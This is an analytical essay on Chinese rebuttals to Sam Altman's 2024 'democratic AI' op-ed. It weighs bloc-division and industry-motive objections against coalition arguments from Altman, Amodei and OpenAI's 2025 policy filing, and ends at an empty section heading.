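# Chinese rebuttals to Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI

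## The op-ed and the first Chinese reply

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published an op-ed in the Washington Post. He wrote that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would lead the world in artificial intelligence, and he urged Washington to lead a coalition to secure the first outcome. He contrasted "democratic AI", which he wanted to prevail, with "authoritarian AI". The op-ed does not define "democratic AI", but OpenAI has kept using the phrase. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes it as AI that rests on "democratic principles" and sensible rules, and that helps people with difficult problems while keeping them safe from serious harm.

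A Chinese news site replied to Altman's op-ed within a day. A Hong Kong columnist and some mainland scholars wrote later, and most of them were replying more to OpenAI's wider "democratic AI" line than to the op-ed. The Chinese critics object mainly that the argument splits the world into opposed camps, that it serves the companies making it, and that the labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" do not fit actual AI systems. Western critics have raised versions of all these objections, and Altman's position also has defenders.

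### Altman's argument

Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, argued in four steps:

1. Only two futures are possible. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, governments or movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench their own power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote, in a passage that Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, quoted at length.
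2. The United States is ahead but may not stay ahead, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it. Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's stated aim of leading the field by 2030. Both are in the opening paragraphs that AllSides' *OpenAI CEO* reprints.
3. If such governments took the lead, they would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. They would also force companies, American ones included, to hand over user data, and would use the technology to spy on their own citizens or to build cyberweapons. Axios, which interviewed Altman the day before the op-ed came out, quotes this prediction in full.
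4. An AI future that benefits as many people as possible therefore needs a US-led coalition of like-minded countries and a new strategy to go with it.

The argument for a coalition depends mostly on the first step, in which Altman rules out any other arrangement without giving a reason. If another arrangement were possible, the need for a coalition would not follow, even if steps two and three were both true. For instance, several powers might have comparable systems and hold each other in check, or Washington and Beijing might both submit to a common authority.

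Altman also sounds more certain than his evidence warrants. Putin's remark and Beijing's 2030 target show that both governments want to lead, but they provide little evidence of what either would do with a lead, which is the subject of step three. Altman also compares the worst uses of AI by authoritarian governments with the best uses by democratic ones, and he does not discuss what a US-led coalition might do badly if nobody could catch up with it.

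Near the end of the op-ed, Altman wrote that democratic AI is ahead because the US political system has "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build. So he uses "democratic" to describe both the kind of country an AI system comes from and the kind of world it is supposed to help create. He switches between these meanings without saying so, though a system from a democratic country could fail to help create a democratic world.

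### The four measures

Altman then listed four things that American government and industry had to get right.

The first is security. AI companies need better cyberdefenses and safer data centers so that hackers cannot steal their training data or their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run a copy of the model. Altman wanted government and companies to develop these protections together, and he said the purpose was to keep the coalition ahead.

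The second is infrastructure, which Altman wrote "is destiny when it comes to AI". He credited the early installation of fiber-optic and coaxial cable with keeping America at the center of the digital revolution for so long. For the same reason, he asked policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centers and power plants. He expected the construction to create jobs, and he also wanted the country to invest in training researchers and engineers.

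Altman called the third measure commercial diplomacy. He wanted the US government to clarify how it intended to apply export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China and some other countries. He did not say whether the controls should be tighter or looser. He also wanted the government to settle which chips, training data and code may be used in the data centers that other countries are building. He added that developers in partner countries should have easy access to open-source models, because he saw the contest as one over exporting values as well as technology.

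The fourth measure, on global norms for developing and using AI, reads differently from the rest. Altman wanted it to include the global south and other nations that had been left behind in the past. He also wrote that the work would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He offered these models for it:

- An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog linked to the United Nations.
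- A network of the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were building, together with an investment fund. Countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their own computing capacity.
- A body like ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's naming system. The US government established it in 1998, and it is now an independent nonprofit with representatives from around the world.

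An AI agency modeled on the IAEA is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument, because it looks much like a third option. China and Russia both belong to the IAEA, and a nuclear watchdog without them would be of limited use. The network of safety institutes fits the coalition better, because its fund would reward countries for accepting the coalition's rules. Altman did not choose between the models, so the op-ed can be read as a plan to beat China while holding some talks, or as a plan to build a lead and negotiate from it. The first reading seems closer to the text, since the dialogue gets one sentence and the conclusion is about making sure that the democratic vision "prevails".

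### Beijing in 2023, the Senate in 2025

Thirteen months before the op-ed, Altman had emphasized cooperation more than rivalry. On 10 June 2023 he spoke by video link to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute backed by China's science ministry and the city government. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) reported "resounding applause" when he appeared on screen. Altman told the audience that great powers have their differences but have found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. He cited the IAEA as an example of countries cooperating on a dangerous technology, and quoted the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

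Altman also asked for China's help with AI safety. In The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines*, a Bloomberg report, he said that alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend, "requires the best minds from around the world", and that China had some of the best AI talent. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), he called for an inclusive process to set international standards, with the same guardrails in every country, and hoped that Chinese researchers would make "great contributions".

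Altman mentions the IAEA in both the talk and the op-ed, but the danger he describes is different. In the Beijing talk, he worried that people everywhere might fail to manage very capable AI, and he saw China as part of the remedy. In the Post, he worried that China might develop it first. The rivalry was not new in 2024. Washington had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and speakers at the Beijing conference were already worrying about "decoupling". The difference in audience probably explains some of the change, since the talk was addressed to Chinese researchers and the op-ed to American policymakers. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can want the United States to stay ahead and still want to work with Chinese scientists on safety. But the op-ed gives only one sentence to the main theme of the talk.

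Altman repeated the argument of his 2024 op-ed before the Senate commerce committee on 8 May 2025. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that American-led AI "built on democratic values" had to prevail over authoritarian AI. By then OpenAI was also offering OpenAI for Countries, a program that would help governments build data centers in return for their investment in Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project.

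The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* still treats the 2024 op-ed as the fullest statement of the contrast. Altman also returned to the fourth measure in July 2026, when he proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. The forum would set standards and give the technology to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, which departs from the op-ed's "no third option", although the United States would still lead the forum.

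### The Huanqiu report

The first Chinese reply appeared on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group. Huanqiu posted it at 11:26 a.m. Beijing time on 26 July, when it was still 25 July in Washington. *着急了?美媒:OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼称,为在AI领域击败中国,美国必须做更多* (Lin, 2024) starts from the Axios interview. Its headline opens with a taunt, "Getting anxious?", and then reports Altman's view that the United States must do more to beat China in AI.

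This is the only known mainland Chinese reply to the op-ed itself. Searches of the Global Times' English edition, the news site Guancha, the state broadcaster CGTN and the foreign ministry's statements found no others, though it is less certain that the news agency Xinhua and the newspaper China Daily published none. The reply is a news report, not an editorial, and its foreign ministry quotations come from earlier statements about American policy and do not mention Altman. A single reply of this kind should not be taken as Beijing's considered answer.

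Lin makes five claims. The claims about ideology and chips are arguments against what Altman wrote. Those about OpenAI's losses and Altman's political donations are remarks about Altman himself, and the one about American readers is a mixture of both.

Lin's main charge is that Altman smears China on ideological grounds and incites Western countries to confront China and Russia over AI. Much of this is a fair description. Altman sorts countries by political system, names China and Russia as the rivals, and wants a coalition to stay ahead of them. "Smear" is harder to defend, because it implies that Altman said something false. Lin neither disputes nor reports Altman's predictions about user data, cyberweapons or the hoarding of benefits. Lin reduces them to a claim that Chinese or Russian leadership in AI would threaten the United States, so a reader of Huanqiu would not learn what Altman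 thought the threat was.

Lin accuses Altman of "ideological opposition" (意识形态对立) but does not mention "bloc confrontation", the phrase Chinese diplomats usually use when objecting to American alliances. Lin complains about Altman's attitude to China and does not argue that a coalition like Altman's would divide other countries into camps.

Lin also says that many American internet users thought poorly of the op-ed. Some said that AI should stay "transparent and neutral", and others attributed the op-ed to OpenAI having lost its advantage over competitors. The first comment could be the start of an argument, but Lin does not develop it, and the second is about motive. Lin gives no names, platform or numbers, so the passage is almost useless as evidence of American opinion.

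One named critic, Jason Green-Lowe, responded that same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He was the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wants Congress to require safe AI. He called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware" and said that Altman was "just asking for investments that will benefit his business". But he would have made an awkward ally for Lin, because he agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls and wanted the United States to take the lead on AI safety. He objected that Altman had not asked for any immediate regulation.

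Lin then turns to OpenAI's finances. The day before the op-ed, Efrati and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, had used internal financial data to estimate the company's 2024 loss. Lin repeats their $5 billion figure and adds that OpenAI might spend up to $7 billion on training and $1.5 billion on staff. He
 also says it might run out of cash within a year and have to raise more. Lin is wrong to attribute the full $7 billion to training, since it also covered the cost of running models for users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* makes clear.

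The forecast held up well. By September 2024, OpenAI itself expected to lose about $5 billion that year (Ma, 2024, *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*). Audited accounts that leaked in 2026 put its 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). TechSpot gives the operating loss for 2024 as $8.78 billion, while the net loss was about $5.1 billion. OpenAI did need more money, and RTTNews reports that it raised $122 billion in 2026.

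Lin draws no conclusion from the losses, but their position in the article suggests that a company losing money has good reason to want the government's help with data centers and power plants. Altman asks for that help in his second measure, which Lin never mentions. Even if Lin had made the connection explicit, it would bear on Altman's motives and on how far to trust his account of what America needs, but not on whether there are only two futures.

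Lin's other remark about Altman is weaker. Lin asks why the head of an American technology company should sound so ideological, and answers that some analysts see Altman as close to the Democratic Party, citing a Newsweek report that he had donated to Democratic politicians since 2013. But his donations do not explain much. In the Axios interview from which Lin's article starts, Altman said that he would work with whoever became president, and that AI was "much more" an issue for the country than for either party. He specified that he meant democratic with a "small 'd'". Ten months later, under a Republican president, he made the same case before a committee with a Republican chairman.

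Lin's claim about chips is the only one that engages with a policy in the op-ed. Lin writes that American restrictions cannot stop China's technological progress and will only spur Chinese companies to become self-reliant. The argument comes from the foreign ministry, which had also called the restrictions a malicious blockade that breaks trade rules and damages supply chains. If the prediction is right, it undercuts Altman's third measure and any hope of keeping a lead by controlling what China can buy. Lin gives no evidence for it, but The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* reported that Altman later doubted chip controls would work.

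Lin also quotes a further complaint from the ministry, that Washington says it wants to talk to China about AI while preparing to hold Chinese AI back. Lin could have made the same charge against Altman, who calls in the same op-ed for a lasting dialogue with China and a coalition to beat it. Instead, the article omits the call for dialogue, the role for the global south and the models for an international body. Axios also omits the line about dialogue, but Lin must have had the op-ed itself or a fuller account of it, because the article mentions Russia, which Axios does not, and quotes Altman's sentence about the coalition with the words "like-minded countries", which Axios had cut. It is impossible to tell whether Lin saw the sentence about dialogue and dropped it. The article also leaves out the 2023 talk, although the Global Times had covered it at length and printed Altman's appeal for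 cooperation between the great powers.

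## Does a democratic coalition divide the world into blocs?

Lin complained about Altman's attitude to China, but a coalition like the one in the op-ed would also affect countries on neither side. The strongest version of the objection is that if a country's political system decides whether it can join, China cannot qualify by making its AI safer. The coalition would then write the rules without one of the two countries that build the most advanced systems, and China would have little reason to follow them. Two sets of safety standards would develop, although a serious accident could harm people under both. Smaller countries would have to pick a side to get chips and models, even if they had no quarrel with either.

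### The Chinese argument

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, made the safety part of this case at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the South China Morning Post printed her speech. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) treats geopolitics as a safety problem alongside the risks of today's applications and future AI. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people should be able to keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together. If countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

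Fu does not explain how rivalry between governments would have that effect. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, describes one way it could do damage. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Governments that already talk to each other about safety have a better chance of finding out what happened before they retaliate. Xiao adds that such talks become politically difficult once each side sees every advance by the other as its own loss.

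Some of Fu's examples suggest that rivalry does less damage than she fears. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, a year after Washington restricted chip exports. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, without the United States blocking it. Fu also blames Washington for the hostile atmosphere and mentions nothing Beijing did to cause it.

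Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of a UN advisory body on AI, took a similar view at a Beijing seminar less than six weeks after the op-ed. According to China Daily's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024), he said that safety governance isn't a competition for international influence and that countries need it because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate.

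Xi Jinping made the political version of the argument when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), he said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. He also opposed "overstretching" national security in AI and said that no country should place its own security above that of others.

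Fu and Xiao do not mention Altman, and Xi's complaints were about government policy. They are answering a position that Altman shares with many people in Washington. Their arguments apply to the op-ed because it sorts countries by political system, though Altman's one sentence about dialogue with China grants part of what Fu and Xiao want.

### Cai and Wang on Trump's coalition

The American government may no longer hold that position in the form Altman gave it. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, and Wang Yibo, a master's student at Fudan, examines how American AI strategy changed from Obama to Trump's second term (Cai and Wang 2026). The paper does not mention Altman either, but its findings are directly relevant to his argument.

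Cai and Wang write that the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all treated AI as a tool and wanted the United States to lead in it, but differed over how far to regulate it. In their account, the Biden administration added an ideological element because it saw AI as a central arena of "democracy against authoritarianism" (民主对抗威权). They trace Biden's safety rules partly to this view. They write that his administration gave risk control the same weight as development because it thought runaway systems, misuse and biased algorithms would damage the legitimacy of American democracy and so weaken the country in a global contest between political systems.

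They argue that Trump's second administration treats AI as a component of national power, alongside GDP and military spending. It pursues that power abroad through exports, alliances and technical standards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration offered the full American "stack", from chips to finished applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. In February 2026 it announced a "Tech Corps" of American specialists who would help developing countries use American systems. A country can become a "trusted partner" if it adopts the American stack and obeys American export controls.

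Cai and Wang conclude that Trump no longer uses "democracy" or "values" to tell friends from enemies. Their best example is the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy with which Washington set up an AI partnership in May 2025. India, which they also cite, is much weaker evidence because a coalition of democracies would have wanted it too. Their conclusion goes slightly too far, because they also quote a passage of the Action Plan that calls for leading open models based on American values. Trump still uses the language of values but no longer makes them a condition for partnership.

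Camps still form under this policy, but around technology. Cai and Wang argue that this happens because a country that has built its data centers on American chips cannot easily replace them, and then has little say over standards, supply chains or the handling of data. They expect "parallel systems" (平行体系), in which models differ in their training data and in the values developers align them to, and countries on different stacks struggle to make their systems work together. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cai and Wang argue mostly from policy documents and give no example of a country that tried to leave the American stack or had to give up Chinese technology to get it.

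If they are right about the entry test, Altman's assumption that a coalition led by the United States would be democratic is doubtful. Trump's coalition is led by the United States but open to monarchies, an outcome the op-ed left out. America could win the contest as Altman describes it, and an authoritarian government could still use American AI to entrench its power.

The charge of ideological confrontation fits the op-ed, but it fits American policy since 2025 much less well. Washington has dropped the ideology but still excludes China. In Guancha's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai says that all three administrations since 2017 have regarded China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI. Partners now have to obey export controls that are largely directed at China, so China cannot pass the new entry test any more than it could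 pass a democratic one. This suggests that Washington excludes China mainly because it is a rival, in which case less ideological language would not end the division.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and China now each lead a group of countries. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Ng and Chan list Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among its signatories. China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that is supposed to promote global AI governance. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish it. George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica.

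WAICO does not divide the world by political system. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) names Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa among the founders, and all three hold competitive elections. The founders are more alike in wealth and alliances than in political system. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the global south, although they include Russia, which is not usually counted as one.

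There is a fair case that China is building its own bloc. Chatham House thinks that Beijing wants to win over the global south and use its support to shape international rules, and a Chinese official said privately that WAICO would expand greatly, mostly in the same regions. In Shanghai, Xi also offered inducements: 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Cai and Wang recommend that China help lead the global AI agenda and coordinate standards with developing countries. If China did so without the United States, it would help create the second of the parallel systems they warn about.

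But when Chinese diplomats object to "bloc confrontation", they mean an arrangement that makes countries choose sides, and WAICO does not clearly do that. Neither Ng and Chan nor Chatham House reports that members must adopt Chinese technology or give up American technology. A government could in principle join Pax Silica for its supply chains and WAICO for its influence over rules, though much depends on whether Washington or Beijing would penalize it for joining both. For now, WAICO is probably better described as a Chinese-led coalition than as a bloc.

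Xiao draws a sharper contrast in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay for China Daily's think tank. It describes "two competing visions" of AI, as a strategic asset to be restricted through export controls and alliances, or as a public good for the whole world. Xiao presents WAICO as an example of the second. This contrast is nearly as binary as Altman's two futures and has the same flaw, because both compare the other side's toughest policies with their own side's stated aims.

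Chinese practice is more mixed than Xiao acknowledges. Fu said that open-source development reflects a Chinese belief in building AI to benefit people. But Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights.

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance despite their rival groupings. The agreement followed Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, five months after the launch of Pax Silica. Agreeing to talk is only a small step, but it is evidence against the claim that a coalition without China makes cooperation impossible.

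### The case for a coalition

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has worked out the defense in more detail than Altman has. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The entente would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for support. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

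Amodei accepts that there will be blocs for a time and expects one of them to absorb the rest. His plan also addresses a problem that Fu and Xiao don't discuss. If every major power has to agree on the rules, a government that uses AI to control its own citizens can veto a rule against doing so, but a coalition can write the rule without that government's consent.

The last step is difficult because China would have to accept terms it had no part in writing, from countries that had set out to gain military superiority over it. A government that expects this has a strong reason to speed up its own AI development before their lead becomes decisive. The American magazine Current Affairs describes Amodei's view of international relations as good democracies stopping bad autocracies, and calls it "shockingly simplistic".

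The physicist Max Tegmark objects on other grounds, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. Nobody yet knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A coalition that won the race to build it could therefore lose control of it, just as China could. This is a serious problem for the entente, because the plan needs the coalition to move fast when Tegmark thinks speed is most dangerous.

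Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access and tighten chip controls. The entente also depends on partners trusting that they will get the benefits. Fudan CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that, a day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models.

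Since his 2024 op-ed, Altman has moved toward membership rules that China could meet. In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic version of his July 2026 Financial Times article, Altman (2026) writes that countries would qualify for his proposed US-led forum by keeping its rules, and that companies in those countries would undergo regular audits. He says every country deserves access to the technology, and he does not name China or authoritarian states as opponents. He warns that if the world fails to agree on safety standards, strict limits may be the only choice left, perhaps with each country imposing its own.

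OpenAI was more direct about China in May 2026, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of a global body in which countries "including China" might participate, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). This largely answers the complaint that a coalition shuts China out because of its political system.

The complaint about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Altman suggests starting with the G7 countries, so China would probably join after they had settled the main terms. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for shared measurements and incident reports and has a section headed "The United States should lead". Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent from the early Cold War, but the Soviet Union was a founding member.

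Enforcement could also bring the old division back. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but, as SiliconANGLE points out, outsiders can see little of how a company trains a frontier model. If members cannot check whether China is keeping the rules, they may admit only the governments they already trust, most of which would be American allies.

### Do export controls preserve the lead?

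The entente needs a lead that lasts long enough to bargain with, and it would keep that lead mainly through export controls. Amodei argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheaply trained model, but he did not see this as a reason to loosen the controls. According to The Next Web, he thinks strict controls will determine whether the world is unipolar or bipolar.

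In August 2025, Altman doubted that chip controls would work, since Chinese companies could build their own chip factories or find other ways around them. He went further in an October 2026 interview with Politico, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. He rejected chip controls meant to benefit only Americans, and said that blocking hardware was not a long-term solution because model weights can be sent over a network. He still wanted America to lead, and said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best model.

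Altman's doubts lend some support to the Huanqiu report's claim that American curbs cannot stop China's progress and will only make the country self-reliant. The first half has held up fairly well. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. According to Chatham House, it ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two from Anthropic. Cai told Guancha that years of chip restrictions had not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier, though she noted that Moonshot's own technical report places K3 behind the strongest closed American models.

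The second half is weaker, and Cai does not endorse it. She said pressure can force Chinese companies to improve, but "it is not automatic". She expects higher costs in the short term and a push toward domestic substitutes in the medium term. A leap in capability might follow only after a long process. If Chinese companies duplicate each other's work or settle for inferior substitutes, the pressure could entrench the gap.

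Some of China's progress may also be less self-reliant than it appears. Chinese firms have obtained advanced processors through their overseas subsidiaries, and American officials are moving to close the loopholes that allow this, according to The Next Web. To the extent that Chinese companies trained their models on these chips, they still depended on American hardware, and tighter enforcement could slow them.

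## Does the race framing serve the companies that use it?

In their second objection, which also involves chip controls, the Chinese critics say that American technology companies promote the race framing because it helps them get what they want from Washington. This framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China must win.

### The charge

The editors of Beijing Cultural Review (文化纵横), a Chinese magazine, argued in 2025 that right-wing capital in Silicon Valley plays up rivalry with China to raise its own importance and protect its interests. They say it has pushed for export controls on China and deregulation at home, and has rushed out AI and cryptocurrency "with little regard for the broader welfare of humanity". They contrast this with DeepSeek, whose success on modest resources they take as evidence that innovation does not depend on the amount of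 capital. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, introduces a translation of their essay.

They name Peter Thiel as the investor, not Altman, and they are not replying to the op-ed. At the end, they say that OpenAI lobbied the US government in March 2025 to promote "democratic AI" and to ban "authoritarian AI" from China.

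Ding thinks the essay makes "some overly crude comparisons". Its sharp contrast between American capital and Chinese socialism is probably one of them. For example, the Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and a stock market listing, according to Transformer's May 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

American technology companies also disagree about export controls on chips. Transformer reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided", and that a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. Anthropic wants them tighter. Both sides say their policy is the way to beat China, so the race framing can serve companies with opposite interests.

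The editors' claim about deregulation has stronger support. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

American critics had made a similar charge within days of the op-ed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who said that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", an industry so important to American power that the government should subsidize it. Bade added that every emerging technology sector does this, which makes it sound like ordinary lobbying. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from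 OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who created it.

Jason Green-Lowe, who had called Altman's safety agenda "vaporware", wanted Congress to write rules on bias, data privacy and AI safety instead of deferring to the industry. In the Center for AI Policy statement, he said these questions were too important to leave to a company "just caught trying to intimidate its whistleblowers".

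### OpenAI's March 2025 filing

The lobbying the Chinese editors had in mind was a 15-page filing to the White House, which was then collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the plan could ensure that American-led, democratic AI prevails over the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China, which is right only if "PRC" and "CCP" are included. Lehane's cover letter links all five of his requests to China. The detailed proposals make the link less directly, and the chapter on government use of AI refers only to "geopolitical competition".

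Lehane's first request was that companies joining a federal partnership be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. He counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in American states that year, and argued that they help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, agreed that the industry had good reason to fear a patchwork of overlapping laws, but noted that Altman had often begged for regulation. Overlapping state laws are a reason to pass a single national law, but Lehane asked for a voluntary national scheme.

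Lehane wanted the government to protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He wrote that if Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American ones do not, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is the filing's weakest appeal to competition with China, because he doesn't estimate how much worse American models would be if their developers had to license the data. The argument would also justify exempting American companies from almost any costly law that their Chinese competitors ignore.

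Lehane also asked for public support for data centers, including loans, tax credits, guarantees and government commitments to buy computing power. He warned that without quick action, investors' money would flow to projects backed by the Communist Party. He suggested exempting some construction from environmental review, perhaps through a national security waiver. For government use of AI, he wanted faster security approvals and federal money for custom models trained on classified data.

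The request about other countries fits the Chinese charge best. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, and Meyer reports that only 18 close allies could import them freely. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but change who was in them:

- Tier I would admit any country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and presents a low risk of letting American chips leak to China.
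- Tier II would hold only countries with a record of letting controlled technology leak, and they could earn promotion.
- Tier III would be China and a small group of aligned countries, which could not use "democratic AI systems" at all.

Biddle (2025), in *Open AI’s Pitch to Trump*, called this an exhortation to "divide the world into camps", which is also the first Chinese objection. The ranking was openly a sales plan too. Lehane described the whole world apart from China and its few allies as the "total addressable market". He listed coordinated global bans on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips, under the heading of expanding market share in Tier I. He was therefore recommending the bans partly as a way to win customers, though a ban that protects security might belong in a national security policy.

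Critics have overstated what Lehane wanted to do about Chinese models. The Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller's research group, wrote that OpenAI had called for banning Chinese models in all Tier I countries. Lehane offered a ban as one possible security condition for data centers that run on American technology, and his wording may cover only models that violate privacy or create security risks. The Chinese editors' summary, that OpenAI lobbied to ban "authoritarian AI" from China, is too broad for the same reason.

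Mueller's group makes a better point about competition. Lehane lists a free market among the principles of democratic AI, yet he wants governments to shut Chinese suppliers out of much of that market. The group calls this "neo-mercantilist", meaning it uses trade to increase the power of the state. The group also disputes Lehane's claim that the Chinese state subsidizes and controls DeepSeek, though neither side offers evidence on the subsidies.

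### Evidence about motive

The filing shows that OpenAI would benefit if Washington accepted the race framing. Whether Altman believes in it is harder to establish.

The oldest evidence is from 2017. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish a national AI plan that year, but its aim was to become a world leader in AI by 2030, not to build AGI through a secret crash program. The official's conclusion is an inference about Altman's motives. If the New Yorker's account is accurate, the more serious problem is that Altman sought public money by citing a Chinese program that nobody has shown to exist.

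Biddle spoke to two unnamed former OpenAI employees. One speculated that the company got close to the government partly to avoid being nationalized. The other said that the national security language was "sucking up to the administration", and that the company based its decisions on how it could win the race. Yet the same sources recalled real worry among the staff about Chinese espionage, which suggests the threat wasn't only a story for Washington. OpenAI's spokesperson told Biddle that working closely with the government is critical to making AGI benefit everyone.

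In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, the journalist Robert Wright (2025) half-seriously tested whether AI companies raise the alarm about China as a lobbying tactic. If they do, those that raise it most should also ask for the most help. Wright had ChatGPT rank the Action Plan submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on both measures, and OpenAI came first on each. With three companies, the same one would top both rankings a third of the time by chance, and a company that sincerely feared China might also ask for more help. Wright calls his explanation "just a hypothesis", and he considers Amodei's hostility to China more genuine than Altman's.

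Opportunism is therefore probably part of the explanation, and OpenAI's heavy losses gave it another reason to want public money. But insincerity would not make the argument wrong. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from warnings about burglary, and the warnings may still be true. Motive matters most when the public has to trust what a company says, as the officials did in 2017.

The critics also have interests, though these don't make their arguments wrong either. Biddle's employer, The Intercept, is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Beijing Cultural Review's editors were promoting a Chinese competitor.

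### Is China racing to AGI?

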